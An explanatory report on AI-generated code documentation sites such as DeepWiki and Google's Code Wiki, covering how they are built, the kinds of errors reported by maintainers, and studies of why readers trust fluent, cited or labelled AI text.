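# AI-written specifications: why they look authoritative, and how to check them against the systems they describe

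## What a specification is, and how AI comes to write a website of them

A specification describes what a system does or must do, precisely enough that someone can check the system against it. "The program saves your work every five minutes" is a specification, but "The program keeps your work safe" is too vague to be one, because nobody could say what would prove it wrong. Engineers write specifications for bridges, medical devices and the protocols computers use to exchange data. Software specifications range from formal standards, which committees negotiate for years, to a single line in a manual about what a button does.

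For most of software's history, a person had to write all of this, and often nobody did. Since 2025, several companies have offered a substitute in which a language model (an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next; "model" for short) works through a program's source code and produces a website about it, with chapters, diagrams and links. This report calls a public website of this kind a generated site. Its makers usually call it documentation or a wiki, but its pages are full of sentences that a reader can only take as specifications, such as statements of what a setting does or what happens when a request fails.

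### Four things that can disagree

Suppose the manual for a program that downloads files contains the sentence "the program retries a failed download three times." That sentence is the specification. The code, meaning the written instructions that make up the program, sets the number to five because somebody changed it last spring and forgot to update the manual. The running system retries once because the company operating it put a different number in a settings file. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project and for what it officially supports, want no retries and have agreed to remove them. Their intent is what they mean the system to do and are willing to support. The correct number of retries is therefore three according to the specification, five according to the code, one for the running system, and zero according to the intent.

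The gap between code and behaviour is the one newcomers tend not to expect. Code is text, and behaviour is what happens when a machine runs that text with particular settings, alongside other people's software. A repository, which stores a program's source code with its history and accompanying files, also tends to hold code that never runs for any customer, such as half-finished features and tests. In Workroom Productions' *Using DeepWiki as a Tester*, a software tester reports finding statements on a generated site that were true of the code but not of the product.

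When a specification and a system disagree, which one is wrong depends on whether the specification is prescriptive, stating what ought to happen, or descriptive, reporting what does happen. Suppose a bus company's prescriptive timetable has the first bus leaving at 8:05, and a passenger keeps a descriptive notebook of when it actually leaves. If the bus leaves at 8:11, the bus is at fault for not following the timetable. But if the passenger records that departure as 8:05, the error is in the notebook. Both documents may contain the same words, "departs 8:05", so a stranger who finds a loose page from one of them cannot tell from the words whether to fix a mismatch by changing the document or the bus's departure time.

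When a model generates a specification site from existing code, it describes what the code does. But "the program retries five times" reads the same whether five retries is a requirement or an accident, so a reader who takes the description for a requirement will take a bug for a feature. The Plannotator project, which publishes guidance on AI coding tools, therefore advises teams not to use a generated wiki as the record of how software is supposed to behave. Where the code contradicts an approved specification, it recommends that the wiki show the disagreement without resolving it. Plannotator adds that calling a file a specification gives it no authority unless a team has settled who owns it, who approves it and how to verify it.

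Checking a page means breaking it into claims, the smallest parts that can be true or false on their own, and comparing each claim with its primary source, the final authority on whether it is true. The source depends on the kind of claim. For "the default is five", it is the code file in a stated version. For "the program retries once", it is the running system or a trace, which is a time-ordered record of what the system did. For a claim about what a standard requires, it is the standard's official text. For a claim about what the project supports, or why it works as it does, it is the maintainers' statements in their documentation, recorded decisions or replies to questions.

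None of these sources can replace the others. Code can show that a request passes through three services, as Plannotator points out, but it usually cannot show the alternative the team rejected or the legal constraint somebody raised in a meeting. Maintainers may know these things, but they can be mistaken about what their own product does. Documentation writers at Google Cloud guard against such mistakes by having a model turn the steps of their introductory tutorials into scripts that carry them out in a real Google Cloud environment. They run more than 100 of these tests a day.

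### From repository to website

The rest of this report uses two products as its main examples. The first, DeepWiki, is made by Cognition, the company behind Devin, an AI agent that writes software. According to Cognition's *DeepWiki* (2025), the product already covered more than 50,000 public repositories at its launch on 5 May 2025. The repositories are on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and readers can reach a project's DeepWiki pages by replacing "github.com" with "deepwiki.com" in its web address. The total has since reached 1.4 million repositories, with more than 20 million queries served, according to ZenML's *Auto-Generated Codebase Documentation and Intelligence at Scale* (2026), a third-party summary of Cognition's material.

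Google's counterpart is Code Wiki. *Introducing Code Wiki* (Hurley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) announced it on 13 November 2025 as a public preview that writes, hosts and maintains documentation for each public repository it takes in, but did not say how many repositories that includes. In passo.uno's *Code wikis are documentation theater as a service* (2025), a technical writer who tried this kind of tool on a personal project reported that a complete set of pages took around ten minutes.

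The work begins with indexing. Some of Cognition's customers have codebases of 20 gigabytes, far more than a model can take in at once, so ordinary software first scores the files and the connections between them. ZenML lists the signals as the folder structure, references between parts of the code, the history of changes, and data from running systems where any exists. The scored files form a network, and a clustering algorithm picks out groups that seem to belong together. Each group is a candidate for a "system" with its own chapter. For the public site, the indexer works from stored files and does not run the code, according to Summify's *DeepWiki*, a machine-made summary of an interview with Cognition. The page can therefore describe behaviour and intent only to the extent that somebody wrote them into the files.

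Accounts differ on how much the project's history contributes. Both summaries of what Cognition has said include it among the signals, while the tester at Workroom Productions found that DeepWiki didn't capture history or intention, and thought it read only code, documentation, configuration and structure. Both accounts could be right, because a record of which files people change together helps to group files but may not show why people changed them.

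DeepWiki next plans the pages, which Cognition regards as the hardest part. A bad table of contents leads to poor documentation however well the model writes each page, because the plan determines which parts of the code are covered. According to Devin's documentation, the automatic plan can miss important folders in large repositories. To remedy this, a maintainer can add a steering file to the repository with notes and a list of pages. DeepWiki then skips its own planning and writes exactly the pages listed, up to 30, or 80 for enterprise customers.

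Once the plan is fixed, the service retrieves files for each page and gives them to the model, which writes the text and diagrams for many pages at a time. In the first version of DeepWiki, Cognition's engineers controlled the input to every model call. In the second, the model starts from the same clusters but can fetch more files as needed, a change ZenML credits with better pages at lower cost. Factory's *AutoWiki* (2026), a third such product, works in much the same way. It scans a repository twice, once for its layout and once for things like database structures and feature switches, then plans the wiki and writes the pages in order of dependency.

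The generated pages also include links to the code. Hurley and colleagues promise links for every section of a Code Wiki page, down to the individual file, class or function. These let the reader check the text, which is a real improvement over prose alone, but the page is still not a primary source. ZenML reports that Cognition counts code files and commits (saved changes to the code) as primary sources. The company excludes anything summarized or rephrased, including its own wikis, reasoning that each layer of summary loses meaning and adds error.

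Cognition kept deepwiki.com free "with the existing generation experience" and began charging for more detailed wikis written by stronger models (*New self-serve plans for Devin*, 2026). The pages people find through a search engine are therefore probably not the best the company can make.

### Refreshing, warnings and opting out

A generated site starts to go out of date with the next change to the code. Google regenerates the documentation after each change. According to ice-ice-bear's *Google Code Wiki* (2026), this happens when a pull request is merged, the step by which a project accepts a proposed change. DeepWiki's update schedule seems to depend on who is paying. According to Summify, Cognition updates the indexes of paying users with every commit, but updates free wikis automatically only if the project displays a DeepWiki badge. The same summary elsewhere describes the badge scheme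 as something being explored, so this rule is likely but not certain. A free page without the badge may describe code that is months old. The tester at Workroom Productions advises readers to look for the "Last indexed" date at the top left, and noticed that the site also appears to store and reuse its answers to questions.

Factory's tool compares the new code with the version it last processed, rewrites the pages affected by the change and copies the others unchanged. The company describes the result as "never out of date". Even if that is true, a misreading of the code will remain on any page that no change affects, and a full rewrite can introduce new mistakes.

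Readers get little warning that a page may be wrong. Devin's documentation promises "detailed and accurate answers grounded in your code" and includes no such warning, nor does Google's announcement. In a general help page, *Generative Code Assistance*, which applies to the services that link to it, Google describes its generative code features as experimental and asks users to test and review code before relying on it.

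Anyone can submit a public repository to DeepWiki, and the project doesn't have to agree. The maintainer of Codebook, a spell checker for code, found the project already there. In *DeepWiki and the loss of control*, the maintainer, blopker, wrote that updating the index required an email address and that companies should ask first. Rory came across DeepWiki's pages on OpenRefine, an open-source project, and told members of its forum about them in *AI-generated OpenRefine documentation on DeepWiki*. Rory had not compared the pages thoroughly with the project's own documentation. Another member asked for news months later, and there was none.

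Cognition's *Removal of Wiki and Repo Indexes for Private Repos* explains how to delete a wiki, but it covers only private repositories. Neither Devin's documentation nor Google's announcement describes a way for a public project to have its wiki removed. A project can't use the steering file to remove its wiki either, because DeepWiki rejects a file that lists no pages.

### Fluent text and true text

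A model can write a statement that nothing in its input supports, because it produces text by predicting one small piece at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a word, given everything so far, and picks one of the likelier pieces. Those probabilities come from patterns in an enormous body of earlier writing, and the files in the input shift them, often strongly. But this process does not check the finished sentence against the files. Suppose the plan calls for a page on caching, the temporary storage of results for reuse, and the files show that a cache exists but not when its entries expire. Thousands of pages about other programs give an expiry time at about this point, so "entries expire after 60 minutes" is a likely continuation, and the model may well write it. This is commonly called hallucination. Supplying the right files makes it rarer, and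 Summify reports that Cognition thinks DeepWiki, when it does fail, more often fails to find something than makes something up. The same process produces invented and accurate sentences, with the same grammar and confident tone, so a reader cannot tell them apart by their style.

The same holds for the site as a whole. A tidy, cross-linked set of forty pages used to be some evidence that a person had spent weeks with the system, because there was hardly any other way to produce one. Ten minutes of computing now produces a set that looks the same. Plannotator warns that clean diagrams and well-formatted pages can look settled when they are one model's interpretation. The technical writer at passo.uno argues that what is lost is responsibility, because readers of documentation count on someone who understands the system having undertaken to explain it truthfully. Layout, tone and links make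 a page look authoritative, but its reliability depends on how many of its claims hold up against their primary sources, which can only be found out by checking those sources.

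## How false statements enter a generated description

People who know a system well can often trace a false statement on a generated page to something in the files that caused it. A function may have a misleading name, or a file may matter less than its place in the repository suggests. Sometimes the files don't cover the point and the model made up the missing information. Sometimes the page was correct until the software changed. Anyone checking a page needs to know these causes because they determine which primary source to consult. A misleading function name can be checked against the function's body, and an outdated statement against the project's release notes.

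### Behaviour guessed from a name

Programmers try to name code after what it does, so a name is usually good evidence of behaviour. A model that has to describe thousands of functions can write a plausible sentence about most of them from their names alone, but the sentence will be wrong if the name is misleading.

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code, including code from Claude Code, its AI coding assistant, as Scientific American reported. Within hours, programmers were publishing websites that catalogued the code, including the slash commands that users can type to control Claude Code. On one site, the entry for "/stickers" described a display of achievement stickers that users earned at milestones such as their first commit or hundredth tool call. According to the entry, the program kept the stickers in the user's profile and drew them in text characters.

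A reader posting as AJRF looked at /stickers first and reported that it instead opens the website of Sticker Mule, a company that sells printed stickers. Anthropic's official list of commands, *Commands*, supports this report. Its whole entry for /stickers is "Order Claude Code stickers".

AJRF did not name the site with the false entry, but it was most likely *Claude Code Unpacked*, by autocracy101. The complaint appeared in a discussion of that site on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. A programmer called codexstar also brought up ccleaks, a second site on the leak, but the complaint was not among the replies about ccleaks. Somebody answered the complaint by grumbling that the animation at the top of the site ran too fast to follow, and *Claude Code Unpacked* has an animation like that. A separate write-up, *CC Unpacked*, describes the site's centrepiece as a step-by-step visualization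 of what happens to a user's message.

Readers found a note at the bottom of that site disclosing that AI had assisted with the curation. autocracy101, who had built the site in a few hours, explained that half a million lines was too much to sift through in a short time. Nobody has published the model's instructions or raw output, so it is an inference that a model guessed the entry from the command's name. But a command that opens a web page has no use for milestones, profiles or text art, and all three fit "stickers" in the sense of reward badges. The name allows other guesses too. *ai-agent 0.13.4*, a programming library inspired by the leak, uses the word in a third sense, with a "stickers" command that has options to list, add and use stickers. Its developers may have designed it that way on purpose.

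Another reader noticed that *Claude Code Unpacked* listed a fox among Claude Code's on-screen companion animals, although the code contained no fox. This sort of mistake is easy to make in a list, because one more animal looks as likely as the others. The author, autocracy101, removed the fox after what they described as another round of fact-checking, and a third reader asked why the first round had not covered everything.

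Names can also be right at first and become wrong later. A maintainer of several open-source projects, who often sends volunteers to DeepWiki, repeatedly found invented behaviour in its descriptions of code whose name no longer matched its job. The same happened with code named after a published standard that it did not follow closely. The maintainer blamed the projects, which had changed the code without renaming it, more than DeepWiki. A link from the page to the code helps only if the reader reads the function body, because a reader who sees just the expected name at the top may take it for confirmation.

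### A minor file taken for the main one

A member of the project that develops LibreOffice, a free office suite, complained about DeepWiki's page on its build system, the software that turns source code into a program people can run. The page was about Buck, which the member said LibreOffice had never used as its build system, and newcomers were finding the page.

The repository does contain Buck files, including some in its top folder, where a newcomer would look first. Ostrovsky added them in a 2015 commit titled *Add build toolchain to upload LibreOffice API to Maven Central*. An API is the set of functions that a program offers to other programs, and Maven Central is a public store of software packages, mainly for Java. Buck prepared LibreOffice's API for upload to that store. Ostrovsky told developers to build LibreOffice itself with a different tool, GNU make, before running Buck. The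 manual page for LibreOffice's *gbuild* calls it the "GNU make based build system for LibreOffice", and the project's current documentation of *solenv*, the folder that contains gbuild, also names it as the build system.

LibreOffice's Buck files do build something, though not the office suite, and somebody had updated one of them two months before the complaint. The model had good evidence that LibreOffice's developers use Buck, but no good evidence of how much they use it for. A list of files shows which tools are present, but not which of them matters most.

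The same folder does contain real leftovers, such as the files for dmake, an older build tool. LibreOffice describes them in a note as "increasingly obsolete" and adds that the project is trying to get rid of them. The Buck file had no such warning, and after the complaint a participant in the discussion submitted a patch to add one. DeepWiki made a related mistake with Codebook, recommending that users install an extension that the maintainer had never finished.

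### Old comments and invented architecture

Programmers leave comments in their code to explain it to other people. The computer ignores comments when it runs the program, so a comment can be wrong for years without breaking anything. A model reads the comments together with the code, and comments are usually easier than code to turn into sentences for a web page.

The maintainer of MarginaliaSearch, a search engine with a sprawling codebase, found that DeepWiki described the overall architecture decently and picked out the most important components, but did well on individual components only when they were self-contained and easy to understand. The maintainer suspected that many of its facts came from existing comments and documentation, and that it might therefore repeat statements that were no longer true, but did not identify an outdated comment that it had repeated.

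Other programmers' experience also suggests that generated descriptions depend on existing text. One programmer tried DeepWiki on a thoroughly documented Go library, where it mostly reworded the existing documentation and added some useful diagrams. He or she also tried it on the source code of *Command & Conquer: Renegade*, a video game from around 2000 with almost no documentation, and DeepWiki spread the contents of a short introductory file over several pages. The owner of a codebase more than ten years old found that DeepWiki described the parts with written notes very well, but described the rest poorly or not at all. Generated text that follows the notes this closely is likely to repeat their errors too. A checker should therefore be suspicious of a sentence that closely matches a comment, and compare it with the code beneath.

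The maintainer of MarginaliaSearch also tried DeepWiki on SlopData, a small, simple library for storing data in columns, and this time was not impressed. SlopData has little architecture to draw, but DeepWiki produced numerous diagrams and more documentation than the library needed. Much of the extra text added incorrect statements, with no apparent source, to what the maintainer had already written.

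A likely reason is that DeepWiki uses much the same format for every project, and a simple library has fewer true things to fill it with than a complicated one. If so, maintainers of small projects can reduce the problem by using DeepWiki's steering file to restrict the site to a page or two. For readers, a site much longer than its subject seems to need is a rough sign that the extra material may be guesswork.

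### Pages that were right when written

A correct description can become false when the software changes. Anthropic's list of commands records how its /review command has changed. It began as a separate command that made a single pass over a pull request without altering anything. From version 2.1.186 to version 2.1.201, it used several AI agents. It then went back to a single pass until version 2.1.223, when it became another name for /code-review, which can also fix the bugs it finds. If a website had described the original command correctly and never been updated, its description would have become wrong, then right, then wrong again.

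Statements about what is missing become outdated especially easily. *Major Hidden Features*, another site about the leaked code, lists 26 commands that it says appear in the code but not in the public documentation. Anthropic now documents at least four of them (/btw, /teleport, /share and /autofix-pr) and marks a fifth, /ultraplan, as removed. A person may have written the list, and it may have been accurate until Anthropic documented the first of these commands. A reader who checked the list only against the leaked code would not discover the change.

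Anthropic's own list deals with this by attaching version numbers to individual statements. It also keeps entries for a few commands that no longer exist. The entry for /vim, for example, gives the version that removed it and the setting that replaced it, so a user who read about the command elsewhere can find out what happened to it. A DeepWiki page has a single "Last indexed" date for everything on it. Readers can tell from that date that the page is old, but not which of its claims are out of date.

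Maintainers who find a false or outdated page cannot always get it removed. One open-source author wrote to DeepWiki's makers, threatening to treat any false statement about the author's projects as libel, and they promptly opted the projects out. Another found several glaring errors, asked one of the makers to remove the page, and reported that the request was ignored. The maintainer of PureLB, a small open-source project, also lost about an hour to a badly wrong bug report that had come from DeepWiki.

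### Missing limits and exceptions

An omission is harder to notice than a false statement because no sentence on the page is wrong. For example, Anthropic's entry for /desktop, which moves a session from the terminal to Claude Code's desktop app, lists a Mac or a certain kind of Windows computer, and a paid Claude subscription, as requirements. Without those requirements, the entry would still describe the command well, but a Linux user who relied on it would look for a command that isn't there.

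Conditions like these are easy to lose because programmers often put them outside the code they restrict. The check may happen before the function runs, or the restriction may be in a settings file or in the notes for a particular release. A model that retrieves only the function will miss it. The maintainer of Lofi, a miniature Spotify player, reported such a case. Lofi can show visualizations of the music, but it had stopped doing so on Macs a few versions earlier because capturing the sound there required an awkward workaround. The project's release notes and issue discussions covered the change, but DeepWiki missed it.

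Explanations can omit the important half of a trade-off in the same way. Clp is an open-source program for finding the best solution to a problem with many linear constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. Its DeepWiki page mentioned a setting called the pivot tolerance without properly explaining it. Clp repeatedly chooses a number from a large table and divides by it. A large number keeps rounding errors small, but a smaller one can preserve more of the zeros in the table, which saves work. The pivot tolerance sets the smallest number Clp may choose, as a fraction of the largest one available, ignoring minus signs. With a tolerance of 0.1 and a largest number of 50, Clp may choose anything from 5 upwards.

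A programmer who understood the method asked DeepWiki's question box what the setting meant. The answer mentioned numerical stability, the concern about rounding errors, but left out the zeros and the default value. Someone who relied on it might raise the tolerance to get more accurate results without knowing that this could make the program slower.

The service can leave out whole subjects when it plans the site. The same programmer looked at DeepWiki's pages on LLVM, a large collection of tools for building compilers, which translate source code into instructions a machine can run. The main diagram of LLVM's stages was wrong, and the overview left out InstCombine, the stage that simplifies instructions and one of the most important. The programmer suspected that DeepWiki favoured very large files, because the topics with their own pages seemed to come from files of around 30,000 lines.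 InstCombine has about 40,000 lines, but its developers have split them among files of four or five thousand lines each.

That explanation fits the pages, but nobody has tested it, and ZenML's account of DeepWiki's indexing does not list file size among the signals. The owner of the ten-year-old codebase thought instead that DeepWiki treated a topic as important if the existing notes covered it at length. Under either explanation, a subject's place in the table of contents is poor evidence of how much it matters to the system.

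### What the maintainers found useful

Some owners who checked DeepWiki against projects they knew were pleased with it. The maintainer of gibr, a tool that supports plugins, liked DeepWiki's pages enough to consider linking to them for new contributors, and singled out a section on how to add a plugin. A programmer who tried DeepWiki on virt-v2v, a large and well-documented project, found the result correct but very superficial, though still a decent starting point because working out the same overview alone might take an hour or more. The maintainer who had caught DeepWiki inventing behaviour also said that it added tremendous value, and kept sending volunteers to it to explore some fairly convoluted code.

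These readers wanted a first idea of how a codebase fits together. They could tolerate a wrong detail because they or their volunteers were about to read the code anyway. But a reader who looks up what a setting does, and will act on the answer, needs that answer to be true. Much of the disagreement about generated pages seems to come from these different needs.

An inaccurate page can also be useful to someone who knows enough to correct it. In December 2025 the programmer Sean Conner reviewed generated documentation for mod_blog, a program Conner had worked on for 26 years. The documentation contained errors, but while reviewing it Conner also found two real problems in the code. When a description contradicts what an author believes about a program, the model may have misread the code, or the code may not do what the author thinks. The author has to check the code to find out which. The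 owner of the ten-year-old codebase similarly began to treat DeepWiki's weak pages as a list of subjects that still needed a human explanation.

Conner could do this because of those 26 years. An error about the program and an accurate description of a bug would have looked alike to a newcomer reading the same documentation.

### From cases to rates

A participant in one DeepWiki discussion asked whether anyone had statistics on how many errors its pages contain. Reports like the ones above cannot provide them. They show that errors of these kinds occur, and for LibreOffice the repository's history also shows how the mistake could arise. But the people who wrote the reports picked their own projects, and someone who has just found a ridiculous mistake has more reason to post about it than someone who found nothing remarkable. They also rarely recorded how many claims they had checked, so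 an error rate cannot be calculated from their reports.

Favourable reports can also mislead, because a quick look misses subtle errors. The programmer who examined the LLVM pages also read DeepWiki's description of the settings files in Compiler Explorer, a tool for inspecting compiler output. The description was slightly wrong, in a way the programmer expected to cause trouble only a month or so later. A less knowledgeable reader might well have reported that the page was accurate.

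Enthusiastic and hostile reports about generated pages can both be accurate, even if every page is equally reliable. Suppose each claim on a generated site has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others, and each page contains 50 claims. The chance that a page has no errors is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%. Nearly two pages in three would then contain at least one false statement, even though 98% of the statements on the site were true.

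In practice, errors are not independent. If a page names the wrong build system, its instructions, diagrams and troubleshooting advice are probably wrong too. Errors would therefore be concentrated on fewer pages than this calculation suggests, and a reader who opened one of those pages would get a very poor impression of the site. A fair estimate would require choosing repositories and pages at random, breaking each page into claims, and checking every claim against the version of the code it describes. It would also need a rule for whether twenty false sentences about Buck on one page count as twenty errors or one.

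## Why readers take a generated specification for an authoritative one

Few people who look up a setting open the code to check the answer. Most glance at the page, decide it seems sound, and change the setting. A page has authority to the extent that readers act on it without checking. Plannotator uses the word for the formal standing a team gives a document, but a page without that standing can still have plenty of authority with readers.

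Suppose the owner of a small file-sharing service searches for how long shared links last and finds a generated page with this sentence: "The server must delete unused links after 72 hours and returns error 410 to later visitors." The exact figure suggests that somebody looked it up. The error code is real (410 is the web's standard code for something permanently removed). "Must" suggests that the writer had the authority to set the rule, and "returns" suggests that the writer watched the server do it. The other forty pages have the same layout, which suggests that the writer covered the whole program and would have noticed a contradiction. The specification also includes a diagram of a shared link's life from creation to deletion, and a link to the file that supposedly contains the rule. Because the page came second in the search results, a reader may also assume that other people found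 it useful.

The exactness of a figure such as "72 hours" doesn't show that it is correct. An exact guess is more likely to be wrong than a vague one, because "after a few days" would be true of many programs for which "after 72 hours" is false. A false statement is easier to expose when it is exact, but only if somebody checks it.

The technical writer at passo.uno found the output of Code Wiki and DeepWiki impressive for the first ten seconds, but less so after starting to read it. The writer also imagined a pitch meeting where somebody shows one of these wikis as proof that the product now has documentation, which would not require anyone there to read a page of it.

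### The argument from lost labour

The case against trusting a page's appearance is mostly an argument about cost:

1. Features like these used to take work by someone who knew the system.
2. Readers therefore learned to treat them as a sign of care.
3. A model produces them at almost no cost, whether or not what it writes is true.
4. So they are no longer a sign of care.

Refactoring English's *Which Design Doc Did a Human Write?* gives an unusually direct comparison of how long people and models take to write a design document, which sets out how a program should work before anyone builds it. Its author, who is writing a book on writing for software developers, needed one for a photo-sharing app and spent 16 hours writing it by hand. The author then had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 write their own versions, which took a few minutes.

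The author's hardest problem was protecting users' privacy while keeping the app easy to use, so the privacy and security sections grew long. Readers of a human design document can often guess which decisions were hard from how much space they take up. The models' versions had all the headings but lacked the thinking that normally goes under them. Their privacy and security sections were generic lists of good practice for web apps, and GPT-5.4 filled "Alternatives considered" with a bloated rewrite of the list of things the app was not meant to do.

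Some signals of authority were easy to produce long before language models. Programs that turn the comments in code into uniform, cross-linked reference pages have existed for decades, and they get the function names right because they copy them from the code. Explaining the system and deciding which parts needed explaining used to take a lot of work.

The best evidence that readers learned to infer care from the way a text is written comes from hiring. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for small projects with a price and a short written proposal. Before language models, a proposal closely tailored to the job tended to mean that the worker had put in effort, and workers who put in effort were more likely to complete the job. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired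 as much as lowering the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Once models were in wide use, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job.

The economist Spence argued in 1973 that a signal is informative if it is easier to produce for people who have a quality than for people who lack it. Someone who knows a program well can write forty sensible pages about it with much less effort than someone who must learn it first. If both can generate those pages without effort, a reader can no longer tell from the pages which of them knows the program.

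*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the same platform around 19 April 2023, when it introduced a tool that writes a tailored cover letter with one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Across 5.8 million bids, the correlation between tailoring and an employer's reply fell by 52% after the launch. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers paid more attention to workers' records instead, and the correlation between replies and reputation scores rose by 22%. Careful technical writers may now be in the same position as the workers who wrote their own letters, because their polish is also a weaker signal.

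Readers of documentation probably adjust more slowly than these employers did, because they get less feedback. An employer sees how a job turns out and then hires again, and Cui and colleagues found a larger drop among employers with recent hiring experience. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) also found that feedback changes behaviour. In its experiment, 577 people used an AI diagram tool that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and those who saw more errors used it less. But somebody who copies a wrong default from a web page may never find out that the page was wrong. People seem slow to adjust to personal messages as well. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of those who write to them, although AI writing tools are widespread.

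The argument also doesn't show that generated pages are wrong. Imagine 200 documentation sites, half careful and half careless. Before generators, 80 of the careful sites and 10 of the careless ones have a full set of well-organized pages. A reader who finds a full set can be 89% confident that the site is careful, because 80 of those 90 sites are. If generators raise the number to 95 in each group, a full set leaves the reader at 50%, the same as before looking. The reader has lost a piece of evidence that the site is careful, but has not gained any evidence that the page is wrong. If most generated pages turn out to be accurate, readers who believe them will mostly be right, though for reasons that have nothing to do with the layout.

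Defenders of generated documentation can also reply that human documentation was often wrong. Even passo.uno, which argues that generated documentation should never ship to users, calls great human documentation "deeply flawed". Determining which kind is more accurate would require error rates for both.

But the argument from effort holds even if human manuals were inaccurate, as long as readers could see where they had been neglected, and often they could. A neglected manual had a half-finished chapter, a screenshot from three versions ago, or nothing on a subject, and these signs warned the reader to look elsewhere. DeepWiki hid such a gap when it stretched the short introductory file of *Command & Conquer: Renegade* over several pages.

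### Errors that readers miss

In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) tested whether programmers notice errors in fluent technical writing. They put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model. They checked the answers sentence by sentence and found incorrect information in 52% of them.

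In a comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT's answers scored 13% higher than the human ones on a measure of confident, influential wording and contained 83% fewer filler words. The human answers warned more often about a solution's side effects.

Twelve programmers then rated 56 pairs of answers, each with one answer by ChatGPT and one by a person. They could search the web and run code, and all of them tried out at least part of an answer, but they still failed to recognize incorrect answers 39% of the time. Seven said that ChatGPT's logical explanations and easy-to-read solutions had convinced them. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, although Kabir and colleagues found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors. With only twelve people, a real link could easily go undetected. The programmers preferred the human answer about 65% of the time, but when they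 preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time.

The 52% figure is out of date because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. The 39% figure could now be higher or lower. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. A repeat of the experiment with a 2026 model would be useful but is hard to find.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. They showed 301 people answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was correct. The questions ranged widely in difficulty for the models, so many of the answers were wrong.

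The score is how often a randomly chosen right answer received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%, while the models' internal probabilities, which the readers never saw, scored between 75% and 78%. The explanations therefore left out much of the information the models had about which answers were likely to be wrong.

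Steyvers and colleagues also varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while the barest version gave only the answer and the model's confidence in about 9. Across the models, longer explanations made readers more confident but no better at judging the answers. Readers scored 54% with the long explanations and 57% with the barest ones, which the statistical analysis treated as no real difference. Most readers lacked expertise in the subjects, and those who judged the trivia answers were told not to look anything up. They were much like a newcomer who reads a generated specification without opening the code.

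Length is sometimes a sign of accuracy. In Kabir and colleagues' data, ChatGPT was wordy in 84% of its answers to popular questions and 72% of its answers to unpopular ones. It was also right more often on the popular ones (55% against 42%), probably because it had seen more about those subjects in training. But in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, an instruction determined the length, so length could not indicate accuracy. A generated site seems closer to that case, because if the plan calls for a page on caching, the site will have one, however little the files contain about it.

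An honest statement of doubt did help. Readers became much less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were much better at separating right answers from wrong. A generated site could likewise mark a guessed expiry time as a guess.

Unlike wording, source links give readers something to check, but they can also increase trust in the answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers came with no citations, one or five. Some groups got relevant citations, and others got random ones from other participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 without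 citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, the researchers found that a relevant citation added about 0.39 points and a random one about 0.12.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that citations increased trust even when they were random, but the results only weakly support it. In the figures above, answers with random citations scored only 0.13 points higher than answers without citations. The paper's one direct test used answers whose random citations people had checked. People trusted these no more than answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, a difference that could be due to chance).

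Participants checked the citations for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. Even that figure is generous, because "checking" meant resting the mouse on the citation number, which displayed the web address. The study did not record whether anybody read the source. People who checked gave lower ratings, but they may have checked because they already had doubts.

A link to a source can reassure readers who never follow it. *Learning from AVA* (2026) quotes one user of AVA, an AI assistant that answers questions from World Bank reports, as saying that seeing the source and its context "reassures you the model does not hallucinate". That reassurance is justified only if the source supports the answer, which readers have to check separately.

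Polished writing doesn't persuade every reader. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026), a study of 15 researchers, participants found AI output so generic that they had trouble deciding how far to trust it, even when it was accurate. Eleven had to keep re-establishing their trust by checking the output. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, suggests that fluency, coherence and an authoritative tone may make a model's false statements persuasive, but calls this speculative and in need of testing. The experiments above tested length, expressions of doubt and citations, but not a documentation site's layout, diagrams or search ranking, so the influence of those features remains a reasonable guess.

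### Labels and warnings

An obvious remedy is to tell readers that a model wrote the page. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt tested this in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), with a representative sample of 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. Everyone read a news article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC page. For half of them, it ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale. It also reduced people's interest in the policy, but not their support for it.

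That effect is small, and such labels lower trust in true statements as well as false ones. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an earlier study in which the label "AI-generated" made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a person or a model had written them. Labels can also make unlabelled material seem more trustworthy than it is. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarizes an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more sceptical of true claims illustrated with them, and more willing to accept false claims illustrated with human-made images. If DeepWiki labelled its pages and a rival did not, some readers would probably trust the rival more for no good reason.

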